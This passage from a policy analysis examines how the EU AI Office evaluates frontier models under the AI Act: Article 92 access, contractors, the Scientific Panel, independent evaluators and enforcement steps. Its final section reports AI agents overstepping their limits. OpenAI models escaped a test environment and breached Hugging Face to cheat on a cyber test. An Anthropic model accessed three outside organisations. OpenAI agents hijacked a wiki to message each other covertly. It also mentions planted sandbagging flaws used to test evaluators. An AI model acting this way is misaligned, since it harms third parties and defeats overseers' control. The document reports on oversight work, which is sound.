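The institute also compares developers, which no single Model Report can do. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the institute in its first footnote for the finding that the length of hacking tasks the best models can finish unaided has been doubling over months rather than years, and that the pace may be rising. The Commission can use such findings for free, but the institute decides when to publish them and which questions to study.

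### What Article 92 allows

Since 2 August 2026 the Office has had its own legal route to a model. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the text of the power, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) fills in the details. An evaluation goes like this:

1. The Office establishes a ground. Either the information it demanded under Article 91 is insufficient to judge whether the provider complies, or the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level.
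2. It consults the AI Board.
3. It may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about internal tests and safeguards.
4. The Commission adopts a decision requesting access. The decision has to give the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline, the fines for refusal and the technical means of access.
5. The provider gives access by the deadline, or asks for more time before it expires and explains why.
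6. Office staff, or independent experts whom the Commission appoints, run the tests.

The Office can investigate a systemic risk on its own initiative as well as after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel, which is the main example of a reason to do so. It doesn't have to demand documents before such an investigation, and the Board can't veto it.

The Commission may ask for access to everything that the provider's own employees can use, including source code, weights, the machines that host the model, and the means to inspect and alter the model's state while it runs. It may set a minimum speed and capacity, so a provider can't comply by offering a connection too slow for a thousand runs. The provider must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. This should cover a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, if the provider has one,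 but it is less clear that a provider would have to make one.

The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging where necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the provider would have a copy of every secret question and could train its next model on them. It might also notice which account belongs to the regulator. The logging provision is one of the most useful in the regulation, because a good private test takes months to write and loses much of its value once the developer has seen it.

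The Commission can find outside experts through an open call and may keep a standing list from that call. It can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, or use a procurement procedure. When assessing an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider may object to an expert it considers unsuitable.

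The independence rule makes sense, but people usually learn to test advanced models by working with the companies that develop them. The rule requires the Commission to consider contracts with those companies but doesn't automatically exclude anyone, so whether experienced testers qualify depends on how strictly officials apply it.

### How long an evaluation might take

Neither text sets a time limit for the whole procedure. The estimates below are guesses, except for the testing time. The quick case uses METR's ten business days, and the slow case uses the Code's 20.

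| Step | Quick case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Skipped | 4 weeks |
| Consulting the Board | 1 week | 4 weeks |
| Decision and access | 1 week | 6 weeks |
| Tests | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Analysis | 1 week | 4 weeks |
| Total | 5 weeks | 22 weeks |

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by about a quarter in five weeks and about 2.6-fold in 22 weeks. An evaluation finished in five weeks could still influence how a provider sells its newest model. If it takes 22 weeks, the provider may well have replaced the model before the Office has the results.

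The tests themselves account for only two of the 17 weeks' difference between the quick and slow cases. The Office could therefore save more time by preparing in advance than by testing faster. It could draft a standard access decision now, agree with the Board to consult it in writing, and settle with each provider how a secure connection would work. The Board expects to meet next in early March, so waiting for a meeting could take longer than all the other steps in the quick case combined.

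The implementing regulation lets the Commission take urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, without waiting for the tests. It can do this if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

As of early December 2026, the Commission has announced no evaluation under Article 92. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler. On 11 September, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could evaluate models, among other things (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission could be running an evaluation confidentially, since neither text requires it to announce one. But four months is also about how long an office would take to ask for documents first and then decide they weren't enough.

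### The wait for Mythos

Before it had these powers, the Office depended on providers' goodwill. Anthropic unveiled Mythos in April 2026 and described it as better than most human experts at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. It gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could secure important software before similar tools became widespread. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* describes the first partners as mainly American, among them government agencies, companies and several banks, but the UK institute could also test the model.

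The Next Web reported that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks, governments and infrastructure operators use every day, but that no European institution could see the findings. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access.

The AI Act may not even have applied. The law firm CMS points out in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that the Act covers models on the EU market, and that Anthropic could probably have claimed an exemption for research and testing before release. A company might therefore keep a model outside the Office's reach by not offering it in the EU, even though the model could still be used against European software.

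OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to a new model. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* noted that a week earlier Anthropic had declined to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and representatives of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier said that once the Office's powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it.

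At the end of May, Commission officials went to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access to its Mythos model. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) gave 28 May as the expected date of the meetings, while Digital Watch dates the meeting to 29 May. That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

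ENISA still couldn't use Mythos after Anthropic offered it access, though some headlines treated the matter as settled. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quoted a source as saying that the two sides had yet to agree on a framework for secure access. According to heise online, it was also unclear how far Anthropic would be able to see into EU systems when European bodies used the model. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* also mentioned a US export restriction that ended only on 30 June. In late July, The Next Web reported that the AI Office and its external evaluators were still struggling to get access to some advanced models, including Mythos.

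On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, a later version, and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected partners three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The confirmation came about five months after Anthropic's announcement and more than three months after its offer.

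According to Techzine, the access Anthropic gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, didn't include its newest version, Mythos 5.1. ENISA lacked access to 5.1 even after its release, although METR, an American non-profit, had been able to test it beforehand.

OpenAI gave ENISA access much faster. The same day, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reported that ENISA had already received GPT-5.6-Cyber and then GPT-6 Astra. Astra had come out only a week earlier.

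The EU was responsible for part of the delay. Anthropic had good reason to be careful about who could use a powerful hacking tool, and Digital Watch noted in June that the EU still had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards. A public body that already had a secure facility and standard terms could have started sooner.

The September agreement also didn't give the AI Office what it needs. Regnier's statement was about ENISA, whose main task is to help Europe defend its networks, and Techzine describes ENISA's use of the model as defensive only. ENISA staff may learn how quickly Mythos finds flaws in European software, but the Office has to judge what risks the model poses and whether Anthropic's safeguards reduce them enough. ENISA does support the Commission's digital department, as Pisonero Hernández reported, so it could pass on some of what it learns.

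From April to September, the Office could conclude that Anthropic's claims were credible, since the UK institute was testing Mythos and the model was finding real flaws. That was enough to warn the member states. But without a test of its own, the Office couldn't verify how much expert help the model needed, how well its safeguards resisted attack, or how quickly a cheaper model might catch up. It would need these facts to decide whether to ask Anthropic for tighter controls.

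### Staff and contractors

The Office's small safety unit has to fit testing around its other work. In its July 2026 recruitment call, the European Commission asks for people who can run evaluations themselves, so it evidently wants to test models in-house. But the first recruits won't arrive before 2027.

For now, the AI Office relies on contractors for much of the testing work. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a tender notice for technical assistance on AI safety, divides this work into six contracts, or lots. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts the value of the whole tender at €9,080,000, and BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* gives the deadline for bids as 25 August 2025. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, gives the values of the first three lots.

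| Lot | Value | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | Consortium led by FAR.AI |
| 2. Cyber offence | €2 million | Unclear |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.8 million | Unclear |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | €3.48 million for lots 4 to 6 together | Lead unclear; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks, such as harm to democratic processes | See lot 4 | Technopolis Group and partners |
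| 6. Software for testing AI agents | See lot 4 | Unclear |

The contractors on the first five lots have broadly the same tasks, though the scope varies. They hold workshops with the Office to work out how a model could cause harm and at what point it would become dangerous. They write new tests that only the Commission has, fit existing public tests into the same framework, and draw up a standard procedure and report template. They also brief the Office regularly on new models, incidents and methods. The Office can order complex evaluations too, such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without a model's help. The lot 6 contractor supplies the software, cloud support and methods for testing agents on long tasks.

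The thresholds could be as valuable as the tests. Providers now set their own, as OpenAI did for Astra. If the Office had its own threshold for when a model becomes dangerous, an official could compare every provider's results with it, even without running any tests.

The biology team is experienced. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) names two partners for the three-year project, SecureBio and SaferAI, and three subcontractors: GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for weapons expertise, and Equistamp for building the tests. SecureBio already had a contract for similar evaluations with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SecureBio, 2026). It has also tested Astra, and if it did so under a contract with OpenAI, the Commission would have to consider this before appointing it to examine an OpenAI model under Article 92. Chloé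 Touzet, who has urged the Office to concentrate on a few leading companies, works for SaferAI, one of the Office's contractors.

Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, started work on the sociotechnical lot in January 2026 and will continue until the end of 2028. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis will write tests and design a toolkit for checking compliance.

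These are sensible tasks, but there isn't much money for them. The six organisations on the biology lot share €1.8 million over three years. That is €600,000 a year, less than many individual engineers earn at the leading AI companies. One serious uplift study with beginners in a laboratory could take a large part of that. The sum should be enough to write good tests and keep a few of them up to date, but not to examine every new model in depth.

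The contractors also can't test a model unless the Office has access to it. They had been working for about half a year when The Next Web reported the difficulties over access. The Office now has the legal power to resolve those difficulties if it is willing to use that power.

### The Joint Research Centre and the planned evaluation body

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, seems the obvious place for a public testing laboratory. Under the July action plan, it will work with ENISA to build a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity by the end of 2026, possibly by upgrading one the Centre already runs. The platform will include cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model can attack or defend without endangering real systems. Participants will bring their own access to models, use their own tools and pay their own costs.

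But the platform is meant to show how well AI helps defenders. In the plan, the Commission rules out using it to evaluate models for compliance with the AI Act, saying that the two kinds of testing need different skills and resources. This is partly true, since a hospital that wants to find its own weak points doesn't need a version of the model without refusals. But both kinds of tester need simulated networks, and building a second set for the Office would be wasteful. The Centre could lend its networks for an Article 92 evaluation while the Office supplied the tests and made the judgments.

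The plan also promises an EU capacity for evaluating models, on the grounds that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. This capacity must cover cybersecurity. The Commission will choose the operator through a call, and said in a press release that it expects operations to start in 2027 (European Commission, 2026).

The new body is supposed to evaluate models for providers and also support the Office's work. These roles could conflict, because paid work for providers would count against the body's independence when the Commission looks for somebody to test the same companies' models. The Commission could avoid this by funding the body itself, or by barring it from working for a provider shortly before an official evaluation.

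The Commission and ENISA are also due to complete a blueprint by the end of 2026 for access to models with strong hacking skills. It is supposed to set out which European organisations should get access, under what security conditions, and what to do if a company or a foreign government withdraws it. The blueprint could prevent another summer of negotiations, but it will be guidance without new obligations. Providers will still be able to refuse access, and Article 92 remains the stronger instrument for the Office.

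### Build a laboratory or audit other people's tests?

The main argument for a public laboratory is that it would make European officials less dependent on others for information about models. During the Mythos affair, they had to rely on an American company's claims and whatever a British institute decided to publish. A laboratory could investigate the Office's specific concerns using test questions the provider has never seen, and its results would be stronger evidence in court than the provider's own figures. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

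The main argument for auditing is scale. Developers can do far more testing than the Office ever will, so the Office could leave testing to them and spend its own time checking their work for mistakes. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, as Christoph points out, so a large laboratory would be hard to staff.

A rough estimate suggests the Office can't do all the testing itself. If a proper test of one risk area takes five people 20 working days, or 100 person-days, testing the four main areas would take 400 person-days per model, or 4,800 a year for 12 models. A safety unit of 38 people that spends 40% of its time on reports has about 5,000 person-days a year left, which must also cover incidents, guidelines and meetings.

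| What the Office tests each year | Person-days | Share of the 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All four areas, 12 models | 4,800 | 96% |
| All four areas, the 3 leading models | 1,200 | 24% |
| One doubtful result each, 12 models | 360 | 7% |

The last row assumes three people for ten days, which should be enough to rerun one existing test with more time and without refusals. The rerun would catch a provider that didn't try hard enough, which is the error a paper audit is worst at catching. If providers can't predict which test the Office will repeat, they also have a reason to do all of them properly.

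Staff who only audit tests and never run them gradually lose the ability to judge them, because much of the skill is noticing when the software has crashed or the model has misread the task. An office that only audited would also share the industry's blind spots. If every developer used the same saturated biology test, the Office could audit every result flawlessly and still learn nothing about how dangerous the models are.

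The Office should audit most results and keep a small laboratory that can start work within days. Five or six people who do little besides testing, with a sealed network, private tests and access terms agreed in advance, would be more useful than a much larger laboratory that has to negotiate access to each model for months. The Office could begin by testing the leading models' hacking skills, where the Commission says its staff have the most expertise and a computer can score many of the results. Biology will be harder to test, because the Office needs outside specialists even to tell whether a model's answer would work.

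## Drawing on the Scientific Panel and outside evaluators

The Office can get help from specialists without hiring them. It can put questions to the Scientific Panel, the 60 independent experts who advise it. A panel member who works on biological risks, for example, could tell an official whether a surprising score matters. The Office can also read the findings of outside evaluators, whom the Code generally requires providers to bring in to test these models. Those findings can include scores that the provider's own staff didn't produce.

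### Who sits on the panel

The Commission took applications from June to September 2025 and appointed the panel on 1 June 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). More than 1,000 people applied (University of Hamburg, 2026). The selection took over eight months, which left members only two months to prepare before the Office gained its enforcement powers.

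The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least four fifths of the panel's members to be nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. At most 12 of the 60 members can therefore come from other countries, and the European Commission's list has 11. The Office can offer its own jobs only to EU citizens, but through the panel it can consult Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to draft the Code's safety chapter, and Miles Brundage, an American who used to work at OpenAI.

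The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The field is small, and according to the university, five of the 60 members, including the chair, belong or used to belong to the same research centre in Cambridge.

The regulation requires members to make the effort their tasks need, but it doesn't set a number of days. For each task the Commission can appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. It pays these three only if the Office requested the task. In all other cases, members only get their expenses. If each member gave ten days a year, which is a guess, the panel would add 600 person-days, a little under a fifth of what the safety unit might have for reports. Those days could be very valuable in fields where the unit is weak. But most members have university jobs, so an official with an alarming report can't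 count on the right expert being free that week.

The panel is still getting started. After a special meeting in October, members supplied questions for the Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. On 23 November, nearly six months after their appointment, they spent the afternoon discussing the scope of their first work on evaluations and the main risk areas, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026).

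### What panel members can read

The regulation gives members no general right to read Model Reports. If a rapporteur needs a provider's documents, a third of the members (20 of the 60) must authorise a request to the Office. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request covers no more than necessary. The Office has two weeks to decide once it has all the information it wants. If it agrees, the Commission can demand the documents from the provider. Only the rapporteur and the contributors may see them, for a limited time, and the Office can still refuse if it foresees a security risk.

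Providers would object strongly to sending their full reports to 60 people at dozens of institutions, so some procedure like this is probably unavoidable. It works much better for planned studies than for urgent questions. A member has to suspect a problem before asking for a document, and no member will suspect one in an odd result that only Office staff have seen. So when Office staff can't interpret a result, they should request a task and tell the three members exactly what they need explained.

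### Issuing a qualified alert

The panel can also warn the Office without being asked. Under Article 90, members may decide at any time to prepare a qualified alert if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The second ground would cover a very capable model whose developer used too little computing power to reach the threshold.

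The alert must include a contact point at the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. A simple majority of the panel's members must approve it, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are full.

The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or require the provider to act. As with requests for documents, the two weeks start only when the Office considers the alert complete. If it decides to take any of these measures, it must first inform the AI Board, and the panel's secretariat appoints three members to advise on them. Otherwise, it closes the alert. The European Commission doesn't require the Office to give reasons for closing an alert, although it does require reasons for refusing a request for documents.

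As of early December 2026, the Commission has announced no qualified alert. This could mean that the members saw no risk serious enough to justify one, or that they had too little evidence to support one. An alert based on confidential documents would be particularly hard to pass, because only three members may have read them and at least 28 others would have to vote for it without having done so. Members also get no fee for preparing an alert on their own initiative. Public evidence will sometimes be enough, though. A member worried about Anthropic's acceleration could have built much of the case from METR's published assessment.

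### Conflicts of interest on the panel

While they serve, panel members may not work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare other interests, including their close relatives' relevant interests, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

These rules work well for professors but are harder to apply to people who test models for a living. Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, which leads the Office's biology contract, and Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for AI companies. The regulation covers a member's own contracts but is less clear about those of the member's organisation. If such people were excluded, the panel would lose some of those who know best how tests go wrong. It is more sensible to keep them on the panel and leave them out of cases that involve their clients. The secretariat, which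 the Office runs with the Joint Research Centre, is responsible for managing such conflicts.

Panel members must be independent of providers, but the regulation does not require them to be independent of the Office. In early November the Commission's list of members still included Alessandro Abate, who by then was the Office's lead scientific adviser. A member in that position could vote on an alert that close colleagues would then have to evaluate.

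### Evaluators whom providers hire

The Code requires signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to running their own tests. A signatory may go without external evaluators if its model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

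The think tank interface recommended a similar rule, with outside assessment by default and an exemption only after a four-week search. It reasoned that there were still few evaluators, and that a firm requirement would give new ones the certainty they needed to enter the market. The weak point is that the provider writes the call for evaluators. If it offers only a week's access to the public product and forbids evaluators to publish, good candidates may well not apply. When a provider reports that it found no evaluator, the Office should ask for the text of the call and the names of everyone who replied.

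*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues that outsiders bring independence, credibility and a variety of methods that a developer's own tests often lack. But it compares most current outside testing to biology without a microscope, because evaluators see only the model's outputs and actions. Such tests can still reveal a lot, as the UK institute's simulations with GPT-6 Astra did.

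### Scoring the evaluators

The Office is developing a system that scores evaluators on how qualified and independent they are, because both terms are open to interpretation. It presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026, and experts from 19 organisations took part. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should know the relevant field, be skilled at running evaluations, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence.

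Participants responded positively overall but raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office replied during the workshop and in a written report it published on 21 October. It describes the report as its current view, which may change as the field develops.

The participants were right to concentrate on independence, which is harder to score than skill. Financial dependence is relatively easy to score. An evaluator with five equal clients can afford to lose one, while one that gets 80% of its income from a single developer can't afford to lose that developer. But a non-profit that takes no fees may depend just as heavily on developers for early access to models, because its research would soon be out of date without it.

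If the Office added the scores together, an evaluator with 10 points for skill and 2 for independence would tie with one that had 6 for each. The Office could prevent this by setting a minimum for both.

The system won't cover everyone who advises the Office. The European Commission excluded the panel and its own appointed experts from the scope of the workshop. Experts appointed under Article 92 face a separate independence test, and the Future of Life Institute (2026) criticised the draft test as too narrow and too weak. An organisation could therefore count as independent when a provider hires it but fail the test when the Commission wants to appoint it, or the reverse.

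### Embedded evaluation

Even an excellent evaluator can miss a problem in ten days with a model if the evidence is in the company's internal logs or known only to its employees. On 27 November the Office invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on a more thorough method, embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines this as an evaluation in which outsiders get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came close to this.

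The call cites a public letter from the AI Evaluator Forum and a white paper by GovAI, a research organisation that is also a subcontractor on the Office's biology contract. Most of the practical questions are still open. The Office asks whether evaluators should see training data, incident records, models the provider uses only internally, and logs of how it uses them. It also asks how long evaluators should stay, who settles disputes about widening an investigation, and on what grounds a provider may redact or delay a publication. It raises the possibility of rotating individual evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods, presumably so that they don't grow too close to the provider.

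Such access would fill some of the gaps in Model Reports. The Office hears about near misses mainly when a provider thinks they matter, but an evaluator could find them in the incident records. With advance notice of a new training method, the evaluator would know which tests to repeat. The provider's staff may also mention tests the company considered but never ran, which would not appear in any report.

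Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to embedded evaluators. Martino Lena points out that only a few days earlier, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the UK institute access. METR did test the model in advance, so Anthropic accepted outside testing but chose the tester. The Office could rely on Amodei's commitment much more if someone other than Anthropic chose the evaluators.

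### Hungary's proposal

Hungary wants governments to make that choice. In October 2026 it published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. According to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026), the team would take part in a model's development and testing, assess its risks, and could slow or stop development if it considered the model too dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, said on 1 December that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough and that the EU should act as one.

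The proposal addresses a weakness, since a Model Report can arrive on release day, after the company has made the important decisions. But the power to halt development would go well beyond the Office's current powers to restrict or recall models, so the EU would need new legislation. It would probably also need an agreement with the US government, because most of the leading developers are in the United States.

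Putting inspectors inside companies would be easier than giving them the power to stop a project. Article 92 already covers the technical access they would need, but they would probably still need the company's cooperation to spend weeks talking with its staff. The Office could start with an agreement covering one company and one risk, and find out what its inspectors can learn before asking for stronger powers.

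### Finding enough evaluators

METR's work at Anthropic took a little under 140 person-days and dealt mainly with one question. The table shows what similar work would require if evaluators did it once a year, assuming 220 working days per person.

| Coverage | Person-days a year | Full-time evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| One question at each of 12 providers | 1,650 | 7–8 |
| Four risk areas at each of 12 providers | 6,600 | 30 |
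| Four risk areas at the 3 leading providers | 1,650 | 7–8 |

Thirty people would be almost enough to staff another safety unit, and they would need experience that few people have. Seven or eight seems feasible, so it makes sense to begin with the companies that develop the most capable models. The Commission also has a reserve list of people who met the panel's criteria but didn't get a seat. Some of them might learn the work by joining a team led by an experienced evaluator.

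### Dependence on the developers

When a developer chooses and pays its evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to avoid writing a report that could lose it the next contract. Refusing payment solves only part of the problem, because the developer still controls access, as Anthropic did during METR's unpaid work there.

One remedy is to stop having providers choose the evaluators they pay. Providers could instead pay into a common fund, and the Office could assign evaluators from those with sufficient scores. This would require changing the Code, under which providers find their own evaluators. In the meantime, the Office could ask evaluators, without the provider present, what access they requested but did not receive.

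Confidentiality is easier to deal with, at least for the Office. A provider may have good reasons to keep details of a biological test or a new training method out of a public report. But the Office can demand the full version under Article 91, including the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's public assessment. Contracts between providers and evaluators should state that evaluators may speak freely to the Office.

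Martino Lena's more basic objection is that extra experts still grade a model against the providers' standards. This is largely true today. An evaluator can confirm that a score is below a company's threshold without asking whether the threshold makes sense. The Office's contractors are working on thresholds that could give evaluators a different standard.

### Whether the Office can judge the experts

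Commission vice-president Virkkunen said in an October interview that some models had become so powerful that they were increasingly hard to evaluate. InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026) reports that Virkkunen added that proper testing takes highly qualified specialists, experience and enough time. The Office needs some of the same expertise to judge the testers. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, a team whose main strength is cybersecurity may trust whichever evaluator is better known.

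Checking evaluators' work is easier than doing it. The Office could ask two evaluators to test the same model separately, then spend its limited time on where their results differ. It could also commission a model with planted flaws, such as a tendency to underperform on certain questions, and see which evaluators find them.

Even a small test of this kind would help distinguish stronger evaluators from weaker ones. If the model had five planted flaws, an evaluator with an 80% chance of finding each one would find at least four about 74% of the time, compared with about 9% for an evaluator with a 40% chance. Members of the Scientific Panel could design the flaws, except for tests taken by their own organisations.

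The Office could also look for problems in the outside reports it already receives. It should question how independent the testing is if evaluators rarely disagree with the providers that hired them, if a provider stops using an evaluator after a critical report, or if a provider repeatedly fails to find a qualified evaluator while its competitors have no trouble.

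## From report to action: the incidents of summer 2026

When the Office's staff or outside experts find something alarming, the Commission has to decide how to respond, and the provider has to make changes while they can still help. The AI Act allows the Commission to take several steps, from an informal conversation to a fine. The first real test of these came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems and websites, which neither company had intended.

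### The steps from a worry to a fine

The Office does most of the work throughout, but the Act gives the formal decisions to the Commission.

| Step | Who decides | Time limits |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | AI Office | None |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Commission | The Commission sets the provider's deadline |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | Commission, after consulting the AI Board | The Commission sets the deadline for access |
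| Structured dialogue | AI Office | None |
| Required measures (Article 93) | Commission | None |
| Fine (Article 101) | Commission, after hearing the provider | At least 21 days for the provider to answer; five years for the Commission to impose the fine |

The European Commission said before August that it would continue its technical compliance dialogues with providers and, if anything, intensify them. These dialogues can start quickly, and a company may admit more in a conversation than in a letter its lawyers have checked. But the fines for misleading answers apply only to formal requests, so a vague reply in a dialogue carries no direct penalty.

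According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, a formal request from the Commission must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information requested, the deadline and the fines for a wrong or misleading answer. Lawyers may write the reply, but the company remains responsible for it.

Mätzler reports that the Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company can ignore a simple request without being fined, although it may not answer falsely, and the Commission can then demand the information by binding decision. Article 91 doesn't make this distinction and obliges the provider to answer, but in practice the Commission seems to be following the older pattern. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the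 company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. A provider that wants to stall can probably delay its answer until at least the second request.

Under the text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of turnover or €15 million if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies to companies that ignore a request or refuse access to a model, although Christoph gave a lower maximum for these failures, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

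The Office may choose to hold a structured dialogue with a provider before it requests information, evaluates a model or requires a measure. If the provider of one of the most capable models offers commitments during the dialogue that would reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare the matter closed. This could be the fastest way to get an enforceable result, because the company has already agreed to it.

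The Commission's power to require measures has a gap that affects all three incidents. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a provider to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern";
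- restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The first option leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties to assess risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. To order a company to improve its safeguards, the Commission therefore has to use the second option, which requires it to evaluate the model first. Until it completes an evaluation, it can negotiate commitments or pursue a fine. It can also take the drastic step of restricting the model, but only if that is "necessary and appropriate", and a court would presumably want strong evidence.

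Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider may answer in up to 50 pages, plus annexes, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can see the file. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case, but it can reopen it if the decision relied on misleading information or the risks change significantly. Under the Commission's implementing regulation, the five-year time limit for imposing a fine runs from the day of the conduct, or from the day the conduct ended if it was ongoing. Every request for information restarts the five years, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court.

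None of these steps requires the Commission to decide by a particular date. The Office's only short deadline is the two weeks it has after a qualified alert.

### Three incidents and their dates

The first incident to become public began when OpenAI models under test escaped their closed environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models did this to cheat on a cybersecurity test and stole no customer data, according to the OECD's incident database entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and reported it to the police before anyone had said whose agent was responsible.

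In the second case, an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

The third case was the earliest but the last to become public. OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to each other, in about 18,000 posts, or roughly 300 a day. Outside researchers found the posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI called the episode misalignment.

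The day counts in the table run from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July for Hugging Face, from 31 July for Anthropic, and from OpenAI's confirmation on 5 September for the wiki.

| | Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Three organisations (Anthropic) | German wiki (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | July, in the days before the 16th | Summer | Spring |
| Developer knew | By 21 July | By 31 July | Weeks before 5 September |
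| Report to the EU | Before OpenAI's disclosure, according to a Commission official | Before publication, according to the same official | No later than September; the Commission won't give the date |
| Publication | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | By 31 July | Early September; OpenAI confirmed it on the 5th |
| First formal requests, 24 August | Day 34 | Day 24 | Before publication |
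| October requests, public from 9 October | Day 80 | Day 70 | No known link to this case |
| Commission still assessing replies, 4 December | Day 136 | Day 126 | Day 90; no separate step known |

The dates when the two companies told the EU are the least certain, but they matter most for judging whether the companies reported in time. The official's remark to reporters in Brussels on 31 July appears in *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a weak source. If the official was right, the Office heard about both summer incidents before the public did.

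The delay in reporting the wiki incident is harder to excuse. OpenAI's leadership knew about the incident weeks before the company said anything, according to a Reuters finding cited by The Next Web. OpenAI eventually sent an incident report, and Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned. But without the report's date, nobody outside can check whether OpenAI met the Act's standard of reporting "without undue delay". The Code's deadlines depend on the type of harm, and nobody has shown measurable harm in this case. The next such incident could therefore go unreported for just as long, even if the provider follows the Code's wording.

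### The first requests and the October requests

The Office sent its first requests three weeks after its powers began. Virkkunen told Euractiv that week that the requests had gone to some developers of the most advanced models, but not to every provider, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some providers. The Office also asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Mätzler notes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on their duties under Article 55.

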